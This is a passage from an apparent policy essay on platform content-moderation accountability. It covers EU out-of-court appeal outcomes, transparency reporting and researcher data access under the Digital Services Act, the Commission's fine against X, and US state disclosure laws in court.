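| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
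|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A post the platform left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removal of the user's own post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspension of an account | over 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |

Default rulings may also explain the gap between two wider figures for 2025. The European Commission reported that out-of-court bodies overturned 52 percent of closed cases in the first half of the year, while Maynard found that 85.5 percent went against the platform in the second half. Moderation is unlikely to have become so much worse within six months. The centre began taking cases about account suspensions in June 2025, and these led to many default rulings, though Maynard's total doesn't separate default rulings from the rest.

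Some platforms sent nothing and told the centre they couldn't find the content, while others sent only the user's profile description. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the centre had been able to decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes by August 2025. YouTube told Courthouse News that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, called this misleading and said that Meta, TikTok and Pinterest had all signed suitable agreements far more quickly. YouTube has since sent its first few pieces of content.

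A user who wins a case may still get nothing. The centre doesn't receive consistent information about whether platforms carry out its rulings. Up to August 2025, Meta had implemented around half of the rulings it responded to, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The record is much worse for harmful posts that platforms had left up. In its coverage of the 2026 figures, RTÉ reported that the centre cited only a "handful of cases" in which a platform had followed its ruling on such a post, and said platforms had rejected or ignored the others. These cases support Douek's critique more directly than anything in the Oversight Board's record, because the post stays up even though the user has a legal right, an independent reviewer and a favourable decision.

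The law puts more pressure on platforms to offer appeals than to obey the outcome. The law firm RPC warned in *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) that failings in reporting and appeal systems could bring fines of up to 6 percent of global revenue. A platform could therefore be fined for making appeals too difficult, but it remains free to disagree with an out-of-court body's ruling.

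Hughes doesn't expect a single dispute to change a platform's policy, but he told Jahangir that many disputes together could form a "heat map" showing regulators where to look for wider problems. The centre has since advised the Commission and national regulators on using disputes this way, an approach close to the aggregated claims that Douek proposed. The centre disagreed with 70 percent of the decisions it reviewed on posts that users had reported as hate speech. That is a good reason to inspect how platforms enforce their hate speech rules, but it doesn't show that enforcement has improved. The clearest results so far concern individual posts and accounts.

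### What twenty to one can show

The European disputes also help explain the Oversight Board's ratio of twenty appeals over removed posts to one over a post left up. Appeals Centre Europe had more than two disputes about posts left up for every one about a removed post. Although both bodies heard many complaints about Meta's services, this difference does not show that Meta's main error had switched from removing too much to removing too little.

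The mix of cases depends heavily on who knows they can appeal and what they can appeal. Until April 2021, users couldn't ask the Board to review a post that Meta had left up. The European centre credits organised user groups with part of its growth. Platforms also differ in how clearly they tell users about the centre. It received 5,194 eligible disputes about Facebook but only 488 about YouTube, and Hughes thinks the quality of these notices is the main reason for such differences.

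The ratio therefore doesn't measure Meta's errors, but it is a useful warning about what an appeals body will spend its time on. Up to mid-2023, the Board restored a post in all but three of the cases where it changed the outcome. That might please Noah Feldman, the law professor who first proposed the Board to Facebook and wanted a "counterweight to censorship", but someone mainly worried about abuse would have less reason to be pleased.

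### Whether a human reviewer does better

Both the Board and the DSA favour human review. One of the Board's first recommendations was to let users appeal automated decisions to a person. In early 2023 the Board cited data from Meta showing that more content was going to human reviewers because of the Board's recommendations. Douek objected that this proves a benefit only if human review is better than automated review, which is what the Board needed to show.

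The European reversal figures are inconclusive on this question. Maynard's totals don't distinguish posts removed by software from posts removed by a person, and a second review may be more accurate simply because it is a second review, whoever or whatever does it. Users can sometimes supply missing context, but Meta said only 2 percent of the information people gave with their appeals was useful.

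A better test would give the same random sample of posts to the software and to moderators working at their normal speed. Specialists who know the relevant languages and have enough time would also judge the posts, and their answers would serve as the standard. The test would have to count both false positives and false negatives, and the platform would need to repeat it whenever the software changed substantially. Human review might be worth keeping even if it proved less accurate, because a person can notice that a rule is foolish. Users may also feel better treated by a human, which would improve sociological legitimacy but not accuracy.

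### What an appeal is worth to one person

The best defence of individual appeals is that they matter to the person wronged even if the system never improves. In December 2025 a Czech photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe after Facebook removed an artistic nude, although blurring hid both nipples as Meta's rules required. The centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. The photographer had a fair claim to that outcome, even though it made no visible difference to Facebook's error rate. People who lose an account, and with it their contacts, photographs or income, have a stronger claim still.

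Douek's case for working on the whole system doesn't defeat this claim, because a reviewer who looked only for patterns might fix the nudity filter and never return the photographer's picture. But the defence justifies an appeal only if it gives people back what they lost, and soon enough to matter. Internal appeals often do this, with almost 50 million reversals in two years. Out-of-court review does less well. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and a default ruling does little for someone whose account stays closed. People who suffer abuse from a post that a platform wrongly leaves up have just as good a claim, but the European system has so far produced many rulings in their favour and very few removals.

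## What disclosure laws have achieved in Europe and the United States

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody complains about. Laws that make platforms publish information could reveal the rest, and Douek supports such laws if they require the right information. In 2022 Douek told Hendrix that many transparency reports had left her "none the wiser" about the health of public debate or how well Facebook enforced its rules. The reports mostly counted the posts companies had taken down. They were expensive to produce, yet Facebook and YouTube wrote newspaper articles urging lawmakers to require them from every company.

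Douek wanted data on error rates, outside relationships and experiments instead of counts. She also wanted independent researchers to have enough access to check the companies' claims.

### What a count of removals leaves out

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts for hate speech in spring and 1,500 in summer. In these invented figures, three quite different summers produce the same published total:

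| | Violating posts | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Published total | Violating posts left up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spring | 2,000 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Summer, with more violations | 3,000 | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 | 1,650 |
| Summer, with better detection | 2,000 | 1,400 | 100 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Summer, with more mistakes | 2,000 | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 1,100 |

If the platform also published the share of its removals that were wrong, the summer with more mistakes would stand out at 40 percent, but the other two would look similar, at 10 and 7 percent. Someone would have to check a sample of the posts the platform left up to tell those two apart.

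### What Europe makes platforms publish

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that restricts a user's content to send that user a statement of reasons. The statement must include a description of the restriction, the facts behind it and the rule or law it rests on. It must also include whether software was involved and how the user can challenge the decision. Online platforms send copies to a public database run by the European Commission, where anyone can analyse them in bulk.

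Platforms also publish periodic transparency reports on subjects such as users' complaints, government orders and the accuracy of automated tools. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have the strictest duties. They must also undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

The database contains the reasons but not the posts. An outsider can learn that a platform removed a video under its hate speech rule, but can't watch the video to judge whether the platform was right. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an error rate, even from hundreds of millions of statements. Leerssen, the researcher who commented on the cost of going to court, has suggested that the statements should have included links to the posts where possible.

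### What the European data has shown

For *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) collected 439 million statements that eight large platforms submitted between September 2023 and January 2024 to explain their moderation decisions. The platforms applied 99 percent of these decisions across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported restricting content in particular countries. These country-level decisions more often began with a report from a person, and they took longer. TikTok's median delay in France was more than 30 days, while YouTube's sometimes exceeded 100 days.

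The study shows how platforms said they moderated content, which outsiders could previously learn only in fragments. But it doesn't show that faster automated decisions were better, or that human review caused the delays. Platforms may send human reviewers the cases that would take longest anyway.

TikTok and X each had about 125 million monthly users in the EU, but TikTok submitted 235 million statements and X about 608,000. TikTok might have had more violations or stricter rules, but there were also signs that X's figures were wrong. X reported to the database that people made all its moderation decisions on the same day that they found the content, yet its own transparency reports described automated tools. Papaevangelou and Votta also cite an audit by Trujillo and colleagues, who found that X had submitted 466,000 statements for a period in which it reported over two million moderation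 actions elsewhere.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs had noticed the gap between TikTok and X in a 2024 study of the database's first two months. The later studies cover many of the same statements, so they are not fully independent. All this evidence dates from the database's first few months, and X may report differently now. Still, it is one of the better arguments for disclosure, because researchers caught the contradictions after the law made X describe its moderation in two places. The contradictions showed that X's reporting was unreliable, but nobody could tell from them whether X was removing the right posts.

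The periodic reports include error rates, but platforms have measured them differently. Zornetta (2024), in *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?*, compared the reports of 19 large services before and after the DSA's reporting duties began. The newer reports gave more detail about why and how platforms acted, and how many moderators worked in each EU language. But TikTok based its "error rate" on videos and advertisements that it restored after an appeal, which leaves out every mistake that nobody appealed. In the earlier invented example, this measure would count only 800 of the 50,000 wrongful removals. Google checked samples of its decisions, which is closer to what Douek wanted, although Google was still assessing itself.

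Disclosure about pressure from governments is weaker still. In their first DSA reports, Google and Meta listed no government removal requests, which Zornetta thought might reflect a change in how they classified them. Facebook's 2024 reports did list orders from public authorities, but in separate tables by country and by type of content. *Counting without accountability?* (2025), a review of seven platforms' 2024 reports published by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, notes that readers therefore couldn't find out how many orders about terrorist content came from Italy. Even a complete table of official orders would omit the informal requests that worried Douek.

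The review found other gaps that make the figures hard to use. Facebook put about 45 percent of its 248,748 notices of illegal content under "other illegal content". Snapchat received 82,011 notices about possible false information in the first half of 2024 and responded by deleting 106 items, warning 255 accounts and locking 12. HIIG calls these numbers absurdly low. Snapchat may have neglected the notices, or users may have reported thousands of posts that broke no rule. Readers can't tell from the report which explanation is right.

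The Commission has since introduced a standard spreadsheet with fixed categories of illegal content. The first reports to use it covered the second half of 2025, the period for which Maynard could add up appeals across platforms. This is an improvement, though HIIG had warned that the spreadsheet covered how many items platforms moderated after users' notices but not what they did with them. It also doesn't cover how moderators reach their decisions. Standard categories would help a researcher compare Snapchat's 82,011 notices with another platform's, but not judge whether Snapchat was right to dismiss most of them.

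In October 2025, 30 lawyers, researchers, campaigners and regulators met to examine the DSA's many reports together. Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025) reports that they concluded platforms were treating reporting as a formality and neglecting its substance. Documents were hard to find, covered different periods and sometimes read like self-congratulation. They lacked detail on which risks the companies had found and whether their countermeasures worked. This resembles what Douek calls accountability theater, though it is the participants' shared judgment rather than a measurement.

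The participants wanted common reporting periods and methods, more source data, and a permanent archive in case companies quietly changed their reports. But they were wary of a rigid template for every document, which could encourage generic answers and "cosmetic compliance". A marketplace and a video service face different problems, so a form that makes them easy to compare may leave out what matters most about each. A common form suits counts of complaints fairly well, but probably not an account of why a hate speech filter fails in one language.

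### Researchers' access, and the case against X

Researchers could overcome some of these limits if they could see the data behind the reports. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two ways to get it. One covers public data, such as posts anyone can view, which researchers need in bulk. The other covers non-public data and has been available only since October 29, 2025. That data could include the experiments Douek asked about, because platforms constantly test different versions of a feature on different users and compare their behavior. Researchers asked for the results of such tests while the EU was preparing the detailed rules.

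By September 2026, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Bruns (2026) reported this in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, citing a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Applicants must show that their project concerns a systemic risk to the EU and that they can't get the data elsewhere. They must also meet strict security standards and apply separately for each platform. Ireland's regulator handles most applications because most of the platforms have their European base there.

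Platforms had argued that their data was too sensitive to entrust to researchers, but Weller pointed out that they regularly sell data to customers. Some vetting is reasonable because private records need protection. But researchers also have to guess what data a company holds before they can request it, and the catalogues meant to help them are still superficial. The data-access rules are the part of the DSA that best matches Douek's proposals, and they have produced almost no evidence so far.

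The route to public data has at least led to enforcement. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in the first decision finding a platform in breach of the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that its advertisement archive was unreliable and lacked important information. The Commission also found that X had obstructed researchers. In *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the decision as proof that the law "can bite".

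In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the archive and researchers' access. X promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop forbidding them in its terms of service from collecting the data automatically. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out before submitting an audit.

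X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied to support X in September 2026. The fine is good evidence that Europe will punish a platform for withholding data, but it doesn't yet show that researchers have received the data. The decision did not address how accurately X moderates. The Commission also did not base the fine on X's contradictory statements of reasons, which researchers had thought might be useful in its investigation.

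### The American laws in court

In the United States, the first state disclosure laws led mainly to litigation. Texas and Florida passed theirs in 2021, after complaints that platforms silenced conservatives. California in 2022 and New York in 2024 were more concerned with hate speech and disinformation. All four laws apply only to large companies, and between them they require most of what Douek calls formalism:

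| Law | What the user gets | What the company publishes or reports |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 20 | Notice of a removal, a reason, and an appeal decided within 14 working days | Its rules, and a report twice a year on its actions and appeals |
| Florida SB 7072 | Notice within seven days, with a "thorough rationale" | Its standards and any changes to them |
| California AB 587 | No individual explanation or appeal | Its terms, and reports twice a year to the state attorney general |
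| New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act | No individual explanation or appeal | Its terms, and reports twice a year to the state attorney general |

The Texas and Florida laws also restricted which posts platforms could remove, and those provisions received most of the attention. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws under the First Amendment, which can limit a government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

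Courts are more lenient when a government makes a business disclose facts about its own services. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, a state can require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Most of the dispute over disclosure has been about whether this test applies and how much work counts as an undue burden.

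In May 2022 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, found that the state could probably make platforms publish their standards and announce changes, but it blocked the duty to explain each moderation decision. YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in a single quarter of 2021, and Florida's law allowed damages of up to $100,000 per claim. The court thought these burdens might lead a company to moderate less.

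Four months later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld all of HB 20, including its requirements for reports, explanations and appeals. The companies objected that they would have to expand their appeals systems enormously. The court answered that the effort alone was not enough to strike the requirement down, and that the companies hadn't shown how it would discourage them from speaking.

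The Supreme Court didn't settle this disagreement in *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, and left open whether any of the disclosure duties was constitutional. It had agreed to consider the duty to explain individual decisions but not the general reporting duties. It set aside both appeals court judgments because neither court had examined the full range of services and features that the laws might cover. A rule that burdens Facebook's news feed might be harmless when applied to something else. The Court sent both cases back and told the lower courts to ask, for each application of the laws, whether the explanations would unduly burden expression.

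California's law failed for a different reason. AB 587 required companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and to provide figures on the posts they had acted on in each. X sued, and in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that they made companies express opinions on contested subjects, not just disclose facts about a product, so the lenient test didn't apply. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce these reporting requirements but kept the requirement that companies publish their terms of service.

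New York's law requires very similar reports. X challenged it in June 2025, relying heavily on the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the California case, which doesn't bind federal courts in New York.

### Whether a disclosure is lawful and whether it is useful

Douek doubts that such laws would work, while the companies argue that they are unconstitutional, an objection that would apply even if the laws worked well. In the interview with Hendrix, before any of these appeals court rulings, Douek named the Texas and Florida bills as examples of proposals built on individual users' rights. She said there was no evidence that giving users more information and more time to argue would make decisions more accurate.

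A law can therefore pass one test and fail the other. The Fifth Circuit accepted Texas's twice-yearly counts, but its ruling didn't make it any easier to tell from them whether hate speech or mistakes had increased. A state could also require figures that would help researchers and still lose in court. A requirement to report error rates might be vulnerable if the state defined hate speech itself and made companies count their mistakes against that definition. A company's error rate under its own rules looks more like a fact about its service, though somebody would still have to decide which of its decisions were wrong.

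The two concerns overlap on the burden of disclosure. Explaining each of YouTube's billion comment removals would be a heavy burden, and few people would read the explanations. Checking a random sample would take far less work and could reveal much more. The Ninth Circuit suggested that California might be able to require companies to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. With suitable protection for users' privacy, outsiders could check such a sample for posts removed by mistake, though not for violations the platform had missed.
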